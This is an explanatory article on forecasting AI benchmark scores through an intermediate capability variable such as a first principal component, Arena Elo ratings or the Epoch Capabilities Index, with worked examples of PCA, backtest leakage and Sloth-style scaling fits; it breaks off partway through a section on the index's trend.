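# Forecasting AI benchmark scores through a general capability factor or Elo ratings

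## The forecasting problem and the case for an intermediate variable

Forecasting AI benchmark scores means predicting how well future AI models will do on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model solves. One example is FrontierCode 1.1, a benchmark of 150 tasks from the coding company Cognition. Each task is a real issue in an open-source software project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an AI agent's patch has to be good enough to merge, which requires more than passing the tests. Someone forecasting in December 2026 what the best model will score in December 2027 has to predict the performance of a model that probably does not exist yet.

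Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to specify how the model will be run, because its score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into prompts, tools and extra computation. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple set-up. The best public set-up they knew of for the same model reached 62.2%, so a forecast that leaves out the set-up is ambiguous by nearly thirty points. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, says forecasters must also specify the benchmark's version, the computing budget during the test and the scoring procedure.

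"The best model" also needs a definition. Pimpale and colleagues put a model on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher on the same benchmark. When they forecast from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, they instead require that no model trained with less compute scored higher. An efficient model trained with little compute can therefore be on the compute frontier but well below the date frontier. *Frontier Lag* (2026) defines the frontier on a given day as the available model with the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale from the research group Epoch AI. That model may not have the highest score on FrontierCode. Under either definition, the frontier is more useful to forecast than the average because the best models determine what AI can automate at a given time, and new risks are most likely to appear with them.

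Release date and training compute are the usual inputs. Pimpale and colleagues treat release date as a stand-in for better algorithms and growing compute, which arrive together over time. Release date can't distinguish a flagship from a budget model released the same week, though this matters less when only record-setting models count. Compute is closer to a cause of performance. Forecasters take its logarithm, so that every doubling counts as an equal step. But developers often train small models on more data than would be efficient, because small models cost less to run. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by working out the least compute that would have given the same result. A larger problem is that developers often keep their compute figures secret. In Costa's sample of 62 systems, all 35 open-weight models have a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed models (those whose developers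 keep the weights private) lack one, including every closed release from 2026.

A score cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%, so a straight line through past scores will eventually predict impossible values. Forecasters instead use the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An x of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%, so equal steps in x add fewer points as the score approaches 100%. The slope of the curve at a score s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and just under 0.05 at 95%. One percentage point of noise in a score therefore corresponds to 0.04 units of x at 50% and about 0.21 units at 95%.

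*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in score no longer separate models of different capability, and cites a study that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. If every new model scores 97% on a benchmark, its scores are easy to forecast, but the forecast has little value. Forecasting is harder near the floor, because a few scores of 1% or 2% provide very little evidence of when scores will start to rise quickly.

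Forecasters usually measure error with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 2, 4 and 12 points average 6 points but have an RMSE of about 7.4, because squaring gives the large miss more weight. On scores between 0 and 1, an RMSE of 0.08 means a typical miss of about 8 percentage points. An RMSE is worth considering only if it comes from a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the method on earlier data and scores it on later data.

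### One step or two

There are two ways to get from the input to the score:

> One step: release date or training compute → benchmark score
>
> Two steps: release date or training compute → capability number → benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a benchmark score y from x, which is either the date or the logarithm of compute. Their one-step forecast is y = σ(ax + b), where a and b are the constants that best fit the frontier models so far. Their two-step forecast uses a line, z = cx + d, to predict an intermediate variable z that measures capability, and then a curve, y = σ(ez + f), to predict the score from z. For z, they tried both the first principal component (PC-1), which is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, and the model's Elo rating on Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers.

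Substituting the line into the curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same form as the one-step fit, with ec in place of a and ed + f in place of b. The two-step forecast therefore cannot take any shape that the direct fit could not. Any improvement must come from how the forecaster estimates the constants, that is, from which models and measurements go into each link. This changes how to read the three reasons Pimpale and colleagues give for using an intermediate variable.

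One reason to use an intermediate variable is that a general capability may underlie scores on many benchmarks. The evidence goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analysed standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. A single component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.9. A logistic curve linked such components to performance on harder tasks. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but the relationship between capability and score was the same for all of them. If this is right, an intermediate capability variable is the natural way to pool data on models from different developers.

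It is less clear what the component measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that capabilities extracted in this way are often proxies for model size, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, finds that the leading factor on a recent leaderboard tracks release date with an R² of 0.505. A forecaster can use the factor without knowing what it measures, but to the extent that it only reflects size or date, it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses those as inputs.

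An intermediate variable may also make the fit more stable. Only a few models ever hold the record on a given benchmark, and each of their scores reflects quirks such as a lucky prompt or training data that happened to suit the test. A capability factor or Elo rating averages out some of these quirks because it combines many benchmarks or votes. Pimpale and colleagues call this regularization and suggest that it might happen, but backtests are needed to show whether it does.

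Their remaining and most concrete reason is that there may be more data for one of the links than for the whole path. They had scores for only eight models on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, and for 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with their own simple set-up. Almost every publicly available frontier model had an Elo rating, so the Elo trend can include models that nobody ran on RE-Bench. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same study, counts this as a partial remedy for the small number of frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar case for scales that combine many benchmarks. A single benchmark is informative only between its floor and its ceiling, while a combined scale yields a much longer series to extrapolate.

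Given the algebra, most of the case for two steps has to rest on this. The drawback is that a second link adds its own error, and any error in the predicted capability number carries through the curve into the predicted score.

### What the capability number has to do

Pimpale and colleagues wanted a metric that is easy to compute, available for a large range of models and highly predictive across many benchmarks. Those are sensible criteria for choosing among candidates, but a number could meet all of them among today's models and still be useless for next year's. For forecasting, the requirements are stricter. There are four, and each is testable:

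1. Coverage: someone can measure the number for the relevant models, on one consistent scale.
2. Trend: the number follows release date or compute predictably enough to extrapolate.
3. Stable link: the relation between the number and the target score stays the same for later models.
4. Gain: going through the number predicts later scores better than going directly.

Poor coverage often rules out a candidate variable. For example, an analyst might want to use compute to predict the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In Costa's sample, 43 systems have a compute figure and 26 have a time horizon, but only seven have both. A variable's scale can also change over time. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a composite capability index, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*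 (2026) reports that the company rescales it whenever it revises the underlying benchmarks. To track capability over time, that study had to estimate its own scale from the individual benchmark scores.

A trend can fit past results closely and still be unreliable for forecasting. Both PC-1 and Elo rose almost linearly with date and with compute among Pimpale and colleagues' frontier models, with R² above 0.91 in every combination. Some of that fit follows from how frontier models are defined. Each one sets a new record, so the scores can only rise, and a few rising points will lie fairly close to some rising line. A close fit also doesn't establish which curve future models will follow. METR reports an R² of 0.98 for exponential growth in its time horizon, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a non-exponential interpretation of the same 15 record-setting models.

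A stable link is the requirement whose failure is easiest to miss when the correlation is strong. For example, a rating z and a benchmark score y might obey y = σ(z) exactly among today's models. Developers then learn to write more pleasant answers, which raises every new model's rating by one unit without improving its problem-solving. The old curve predicts a score of 88% for a new model with a rating of 2, but the model scores 73%. Rating and score still correlate perfectly among the new models, and strongly across old and new models together, yet all forecasts for new models that use the old curve are too high.

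Pimpale and colleagues fit their second link, from capability to score, on all models, including those far below the frontier, because they assume the same relation holds for frontier models. They also warn that nearly all their data come from models that improved mainly through larger training runs, before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. There is some evidence that such a change can make a fitted relation unreliable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes a method in which one language model compares transcripts of other models' work and infers their capability. Calibrated on models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The analogy is loose because the method used transcripts rather than a capability index, but forecasters should be concerned about the same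 kind of error.

Even if the link between an index and a benchmark is stable, forecasting through the index may not improve on forecasting directly from release date. For example, an index that rises by exactly one unit a month would cover every model, follow a perfect trend, and correlate with any benchmark on which scores have gone up. But it would only restate the release date, so a forecast through it would be identical to a direct one, provided that both use the same models.

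An intermediate variable can also make forecasts worse. Elo tracked compute closely in Pimpale and colleagues' data, but in their backtest, predicting scores from compute through Elo had an RMSE of 0.197, compared with 0.119 for predicting them directly from compute. Anyone who had looked only at the correlation between compute and Elo would have picked the worse method. When the input was release date instead, going through Elo improved the forecasts. Both results are based on few frontier models, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little.

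### Forecasting a model and filling in a score

The forecasts discussed so far are for models that do not exist yet. A similar-looking but much easier task is to predict how an existing model would do on a benchmark it has not been run on, given its scores on other benchmarks. This fills in a gap in the score matrix, the table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a predictor for missing benchmark scores from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which fewer than a quarter of the cells had a score. In one test, for each of 27 newly released models, they trained the predictor only on models that had come out earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten, though part of this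 drop occurs because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. The test resembles a forecast in that it uses only earlier models for training. But a model that will come out in December 2027 has no known scores, so forecasters have to extrapolate its capability number.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because published results often have features of both. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from a curve fitted only on weaker models. This tested the link between capability and score beyond the range of the data, but it also relied on GPT-4's own results on simpler benchmarks, which nobody had before GPT-4 existed. The error measured in such a test covers only the link between capability and score, so a forecaster has to add the error in predicting the capability number.

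## Computing a first principal component from benchmark scores

The first principal component (PC-1) turns a table of benchmark scores into one number per model, using the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. Statistical software finds them almost instantly with a method called principal component analysis (PCA). The forecaster's own decisions mostly concern the table that goes into it, and they can change the result a lot. The procedure is:

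1. Choose the benchmarks and the models, and enter the scores in a score matrix.
2. Deal with empty cells, either by dropping rows and columns or by filling in estimates.
3. Standardise each column: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark.
4. Find the direction of greatest variance. Of all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, this is the set for which the weighted sum varies most between models. Mathematically, it is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in the table of correlations between benchmarks. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.)
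5. Read off the weights, each model's PC-1 score (the weighted sum of its standardised results) and the share of variance explained, which is the eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks.

The sign of the weights is arbitrary. If better models come out with lower scores, the forecaster flips all the signs.

### A worked example

Suppose that three standardised benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7. Their correlation matrix is:

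```
1.0  0.7  0.7
0.7  1.0  0.7
0.7  0.7  1.0
```

Each pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, 0.7, so PC-1 weights all three equally. Multiplying the correlation matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 2(0.7) = 2.4 in every row, so the largest eigenvalue is 2.4. Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, and PC-1 accounts for 2.4/3 = 80% of it. The squared weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3, or 0.577. A model at +1, +0.5 and 0 standard deviations on the three benchmarks therefore has a PC-1 score of 0.577 × 1.5 = 0.87. PC-1 has a standard deviation of √2.4 = 1.55, so this model is about 0.56 standard deviations above the average.

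If every pair of p benchmarks has the same positive correlation ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (p − 1)ρ. For eight benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7, this is 5.9, so PC-1 explains 5.9/8, or 74%, of the variance. PC-1's share is at least 1/p even for unrelated benchmarks, so a PC-1 that explains 35% of the variance in three benchmarks is barely above the 33% minimum and shows almost no shared variation.

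Dividing the eigenvalue by p gives PC-1's share of the variance as ρ + (1 − ρ)/p, which is 0.7 + 0.1 in the example. A related method, factor analysis, would attribute only the first term, 70% of the variance, to a shared ability. It assumes that each score combines this ability with something specific to that benchmark, including noise, and it estimates the shared part separately. PC-1 includes another 10% because it is a sum of the scores themselves, including their benchmark-specific parts. With eight benchmarks at the same correlation, the extra amount is less than 4% and the choice of method matters little, but with three or four, PC-1's share overstates how much the benchmarks have in common.

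### Preparing the table

PC-1 can only reflect abilities that the chosen benchmarks test. Ruan and colleagues, who first used principal components to build scaling laws across model families, chose eight benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge; ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for commonsense reasoning; GSM8K for mathematics; HumanEval for programming; TruthfulQA for truthfulness; and XWinograd for multilingual ability. When they tried to predict how well models transcribe words into phonetic symbols, the results did not follow the predicted curve exactly. They suspect that none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill well.

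Scores on one benchmark can also fall as scores on the others rise. In the same data, the largest Pythia model scores higher than the smallest on HellaSwag (70% versus 27%) but lower on TruthfulQA (33% versus 48%). Anyone who adds such a benchmark to broaden the index should check the sign of its weight.

Duplicate benchmarks are harder to notice. Suppose we add a fourth column to the worked example that is an exact copy of the first. PCA then gives each copy a weight of 0.53 and each of the other two benchmarks 0.47. The duplicated benchmark has a combined weight of 1.05, more than twice that of either of the others, but the share of variance explained only rises from 80% to 81%. Real tables contain near-copies, such as MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Averaging such columns into one before running the PCA avoids most of the problem.

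Saturated benchmarks are a problem for PCA because it assumes linear relationships. An easy test and a hard test of the same ability will not correlate perfectly, since scores on the easy one level off just as scores on the hard one start to rise. This difference in difficulty can then produce an extra component that looks like a separate ability. If the table contains only recent frontier models, the scores on an easy benchmark may all fall between 96% and 98%, and standardising gives that noise the same variance as any other column. PCA will usually give the column a low weight, but with few models a chance correlation can give it a high one.

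Mixing easy and hard benchmarks helps PC-1 distinguish models over a wide range of capability. Ruan and colleagues found that large models' scores levelled off on HellaSwag and Winogrande, while small models scored no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K. But PC-1 rose smoothly across at least five orders of magnitude. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles differences in difficulty more directly, by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability.

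Standardising the scores affects both the benchmarks' weights and PC-1's share of the variance. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 and have standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, standardising gives each a weight of 0.71, and PC-1 holds 85% of the variance. If the forecaster subtracts the means but doesn't divide by the standard deviations, the weights become 0.98 and 0.18 and the share rises to 97%, so PC-1 is little more than the first benchmark. Ruan and colleagues skipped the division because most of their scores already ran from 0 to 1. This reduces the influence of TruthfulQA in their data, because models range from about 32% to 60% on it, compared with 27% to 89% on HellaSwag. PC-1's share of the variance in their data is also not directly comparable with a share from standardised data.

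Some forecasters might convert each score s to its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), before the PCA. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, so if scores rise with capability along a logistic curve, their logits rise linearly, as PCA assumes. However, the conversion greatly amplifies noise near 0% and 100%, and a score of exactly 0% has no finite logit. Several small models in Ruan and colleagues' table score exactly 0% on HumanEval. Ruan and colleagues ran the PCA on raw scores and applied the logistic curve only when predicting the target.

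Fewer than 1% of their scores were missing, so empty cells were a small problem. They filled each gap with the column mean, computed PC-1, replaced the filled values with the ones PC-1 implied, and repeated the last two steps until the values settled. In a sparse table this method becomes circular, because the filled cells agree perfectly with PC-1. The more gaps there are, the more variance PC-1 seems to explain. A high share of variance would therefore be weak evidence of a common factor in a table as sparse as the one Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, if it were filled this way.

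### Two leaks that spoil a test

A backtest is only informative if the forecaster could have computed everything in it at the time. PC-1 makes this easy to get wrong.

Leaving the target benchmark in the PCA is one source of leakage, because PC-1 then contains the score it is supposed to predict. In the worked example, PC-1 from all three benchmarks has a correlation of 0.89 with each of them. If the forecaster builds PC-1 from only the first two, its correlation with the third falls to 0.76, and the share of the third's variance that it accounts for falls from 80% to 58%. Even if the three benchmarks were unrelated, their average would have a correlation of 0.58 with each one. Including benchmarks closely related to the target causes a milder version of the same problem, so Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, whenever the target was arithmetic or GSM8K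 itself under a different prompting method.

The other leak comes from computing the weights with later models. Suppose every model before the cut-off date scores close to zero on a hard benchmark, and later models improve on it quickly. Its scores in the early data are mostly noise, so the benchmark tends to get little weight. It gets a large weight once the later models are included, because its scores then rise along with those on the other benchmarks. A forecaster who uses the full data is relying on the knowledge that this benchmark was about to become informative.

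The means, standard deviations and filled-in cells can leak information about the later models in the same way. A forecaster can prevent this by computing all of them, and the weights, from the earlier models only, then applying them unchanged to the later ones. Ruan and colleagues did this for both the PCA and filling in missing scores.

### Observational scaling laws

A conventional scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute. The difficulty is that developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so each family of models needs its own curve, and most families have only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues put capability between the two:

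> capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f
>
> score = σ(β × capability + α)

Here θ_f and ν_f depend on the family f, while β and α are the same for every family. According to Kearns, earlier work had already found that a logistic curve was the most accurate way to relate scale to individual benchmark scores. The new method replaces scale with a capability estimated from public benchmark results. It is "observational" because it needs no new training runs, and it works for closed models whose compute is secret.

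The study drew on about 100 public models. Its main PCA used 77 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. PC-1 explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks. PC-2 emphasised mathematics and coding, and PC-3 mainly reflected programming. Together, the three components explained about 97% of the variance.

The slope of PC-1 against the logarithm of compute differed widely between families. Ten times as much compute raised PC-1 by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. The Llama 2 line fit almost perfectly, but it was based on only three models.

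To test the second equation, the study used tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly at a certain size. By default, it fitted the curve on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, too many of those 47 models had nearly perfect scores, so the study cut the compute threshold to a quarter. The table gives the RMSE on the held-out models, converted from the study's mean squared errors.

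| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from three components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The fitted curves may also explain why abilities can appear to emerge suddenly, since a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump when there are only a few models. For unscrambling words, the curve gives a score of about 43% for a model as capable as Llama 2 70B, about 9% for a Llama 2 model with a tenth of the 70B model's compute, and about 85% for one with ten times as much.

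These are large improvements over compute, but the comparison favors the components. They are calculated from each held-out model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, whereas the compute-based prediction uses a single curve for all families and no information about the model's actual performance. The models were also split by compute rather than date. The training set includes Gemma 2B, from 2024, and the held-out set includes Llama 65B, from 2023. The test therefore supports a stable link between capability and score as models get larger, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts over time.

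A later test was closer to a real forecast. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for GSM8K with simple prompting, though still better than predictions from compute. The equations again used the new models' own benchmark scores as inputs, so the test didn't require forecasting capability.

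For agents, the study held out the top 10% of models on two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. These included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The RMSE was small, about 0.015 on AgentBench and 0.06 on AgentBoard, but it was measured on very few models. In a harder test that held out the top 20% on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

All these results used three components. Ruan and colleagues compared one to four and found that three gave the most consistently good predictions, although two did as well on some agent tasks. Pimpale and colleagues used only PC-1 in their forecasts. One component is simpler to extrapolate because each extra component needs its own trend, and components that explain little variance tend to have noisier trends.

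But the discarded components can matter for a particular target. In the fitted equation for three-digit subtraction, the coefficients on PC-1, PC-2 and PC-3 are 6.0, 8.7 and 39.6. PC-3 varies much less between models, so its coefficient overstates its relative importance, but it clearly contributes a lot to that prediction. The strong results from 2024 are therefore not direct evidence for forecasts that use PC-1 alone.

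### From components to skills: Sloth

PCA finds the components without any reference to compute, and a separate step then relates them to it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, estimate everything together. Their method assumes that a few unobserved skills determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, much as factor analysis does. It has two parts:

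> skill = family efficiency + a × log(size) + b × log(data) + c × log(size) × log(data)
>
> score = g + (1 − g) × σ(weighted sum of skills + constant)

Size is the number of parameters, data is the amount of training text, and g is the lowest score the curve allows, such as 25% for guessing on a test with four options. Each family has its own efficiency for each skill, which accounts for differences in data quality and later training. The constants a, b and c are the same for all families. The most flexible version also estimates the shape of each benchmark's curve instead of assuming that it is logistic.

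Sloth has fewer parameters because it shares so much between families. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, it has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a model that fits a separate compute curve to each benchmark, with a different starting level for each family.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. For each test family, they put only its smallest model in the training data and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points.

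| Method | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, one curve for all families | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| Compute, with a level for each family | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Size and data, without shared skills | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Compute through one to four principal components | 6.0–7.3 | 5.4–6.0 |
| Sloth with one skill | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Sloth with two to four skills | 4.1–4.3 | 2.9–3.5 |

Much of the gain comes from knowing the family's level. On the first leaderboard, this cuts the error from 7.8 to 4.9 points before any shared skills are added, and Sloth then improves on size and data alone by at most 0.3 points. The shared skills help more on the second leaderboard. On both leaderboards, using a single skill gives worse forecasts than using several, which is another reason for caution about forecasts that rely on one number.

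The result most relevant to two-step forecasting is that predicting scores through principal components worked worse than predicting them directly from compute with a separate level for each model family. Maia Polo and colleagues observe that the component method often produced curves that were too flat and so underestimated the larger models' scores. This is partly because they adapted the method to predict the components from compute and convert them back to scores with a straight-line formula, without a logistic curve. When they gave both methods the benchmark results of the models whose scores were being predicted, as Ruan and colleagues had done, the two methods had similar errors on new tasks.

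With three skills, the method produced one that the researchers named reasoning, which matters most for mathematics and science benchmarks, and two others that they named knowledge and instruction following. These names are their interpretation. Many different sets of skills would give the same predictions, and the researchers chose among them by rotating the skills until each benchmark depended mainly on one or two. With four skills, the instruction-following interpretation no longer fits. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, applies the approach to individual questions, separating a model's ability from the characteristics of each question.

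Sloth can predict benchmark scores for a model that nobody has trained yet. In one test, Maia Polo and colleagues left out Llama 3 70B, predicted its skills from its size and training data, and then used those skills to predict its coding score with what they call decent accuracy. But the data used to fit Sloth included the smaller Llama 3 8B, and the method usually needs at least one model from the same family, because a family's efficiency is unknown until someone has tested one of its models.

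The observational method needs at least two models from a family to forecast a new member that doesn't exist yet, because the forecaster must estimate both the family's slope θ_f and its level ν_f. If the new model already exists, the forecaster can compute its components directly from its own benchmark scores.

Someone forecasting the best score in December 2027 may have neither, because the leading model could come from a family that does not exist yet. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried giving all families the same efficiency, which removes the requirement. This worked well for some benchmarks, but the average error on the first leaderboard was more than 10 points for certain families, such as CodeLlama.

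Another option is to model only what the best developers achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* predicts a high percentile of benchmark scores directly from compute, so it needs no estimate of any model family's efficiency. The paper fitted this upper boundary on earlier models and checked it on later ones. The boundary was mostly stable across tasks, except in mathematical reasoning, where it kept rising over time.

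## Placing sparse and saturated benchmarks on one scale

PCA works on a table with few gaps, but a table that covers several years of AI progress is mostly gaps. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once it is saturated, and few people run old models on new benchmarks that those models would fail. A model from 2023 might have scores on HellaSwag and MMLU, and a model from 2026 only on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. PCA starts from the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which can't be calculated for HellaSwag and FrontierMath if no model has scores on both.

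Filling each missing score with the benchmark's average can put models in the wrong order. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy benchmark with an average of 60%, and a new model scores 30% on a hard benchmark with an average of 40%. PC-1 then ranks the old model above the new one, because the old model scored above average and the new one scored below. A standardised score only compares a model with others tested on the same benchmark, and here the new model was compared with much stronger models. Keeping only recent models and benchmarks would leave fewer gaps, but it would lose the long history that makes a capability index worth extrapolating.

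### Fitting capability and difficulty together

The alternative is to estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind do this with one equation:

> score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, α is large and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The equation resembles those of item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates students' ability from their answers to individual exam questions. Ho and colleagues instead use average scores on whole benchmarks, because question-level results are often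 unavailable.

When one model has scores on two benchmarks, those scores can be used to place both benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose both have a slope of 4, and one model scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. Its capability is then 0.5 units above the difficulty of the first and 0.5 units below that of the second, so the two difficulties are 1 unit apart. An older model that scored 50% on the easier benchmark would be predicted to score 2% on the harder one, even if nobody has tested it there. A newer model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark is 1 unit more capable than the older model, although the two models have no benchmark in common. A chain of such overlaps can connect models released many years apart.

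With only one shared model, the estimated gap would depend heavily on that model's quirks, so the method needs plenty of overlap. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. About 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and the average model had about seven scores. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others come from outside sources whose set-ups vary. Where a model had several scores on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They excluded the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench Verified, so a forecast of that benchmark through the index applies to fairly ordinary set-ups.

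A standard least-squares routine estimates the 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes in a few seconds. It minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not build in any steady rise in estimated capability over time. This makes the index a fairer candidate for a two-step forecast than one that assumes a relationship with date or compute from the start.

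The scale's unit and zero point have to be chosen, because the scores don't determine them. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old commonsense benchmark, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A capability of zero therefore means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande. Its questions have two options, so a model could also get 50% by guessing, but the basic equation doesn't account for guessing.

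The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, uses the same method but sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units, these models score about 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points. The index now combines 41 benchmarks. Its zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

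The gaps between models depend on which S-shaped curve is assumed for the scores. With a different curve, the same data would give different gaps, and a trend that looks straight on the current scale could bend. The gaps also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, much like duplicating a column in PCA.

### From capability to a predicted score

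An invented benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.5 illustrates the curve. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of o1 and GPT-5 shown in the table, with both models at their "high" reasoning setting. The last row adds 0.55 units, their estimate of how much the frontier rises in a year.

| Model | C | α(C − D) | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.28 | −0.88 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.60 | 65% |
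| Frontier model a year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 94% |

The step from o1 to GPT-5 is 0.37 units and adds 36 points. The next step is 1.5 times as large but adds only 29 points, because the benchmark is close to saturation. For the same reason, errors in the trend have little effect on the forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise is 0.45 to 0.67 units, which gives scores between 92% and 96%.

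The choice of difficulty and slope matters much more for benchmarks that are still too hard for every model. Suppose GPT-5 scores only 3% on another benchmark. A difficulty of 3.5 with a slope of 4 would fit that score, and so would a difficulty of 3.2 with a slope of about 6.2. For a model with a capability of 3.20, the first pair predicts 23% and the second 50%. The forecaster cannot choose between them until some model scores well above the floor. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates are somewhat too high for the newest benchmarks, because most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If so, forecasts for those benchmarks would tend to be too low when scores start to climb.

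### How well one number reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues compared each benchmark's actual scores with those implied by the fitted equation. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These values measure fit rather than forecasting accuracy, because the estimates of capability, difficulty and slope came from the same scores. When a model has only about seven scores, each one noticeably shifts the model's estimated capability towards a value that fits that score.

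Predictions can also have large errors even when R² is high. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.81 corresponds to a typical error of 11 points, and an R² of 0.71 to more than 13 points. Much of the variation the index explains is the difference between weak and strong models, which helps little in predicting the next record score.

The link to METR's time horizon is a somewhat harder test, because the time horizon is not among the index's ingredients. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. The resulting formula, with the horizon in minutes, is:

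> time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so at 0.55 units per year the horizon doubles about every four months.

Individual benchmarks generally did worse, mostly for lack of data. Twenty of the 38 had fewer than five models in common with METR's results, which Ho and colleagues considered too few to test. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and so few points can easily produce a correlation that high by chance. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average time horizon.

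The index's advantage is therefore largely coverage, the first requirement for an intermediate variable. However, the 60/40 split was random, so the line could be fitted to models released after the ones it was tested on. The result shows that capability and time horizon moved together across the period, but not that a line fitted to the early models would have predicted the later ones.

### The trend and its break

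Ho and colleagues forecast the index by fitting a straight line to the models that had the highest estimated capability at release. The line rises 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, and reaches roughly 4.4 units by October 2028.

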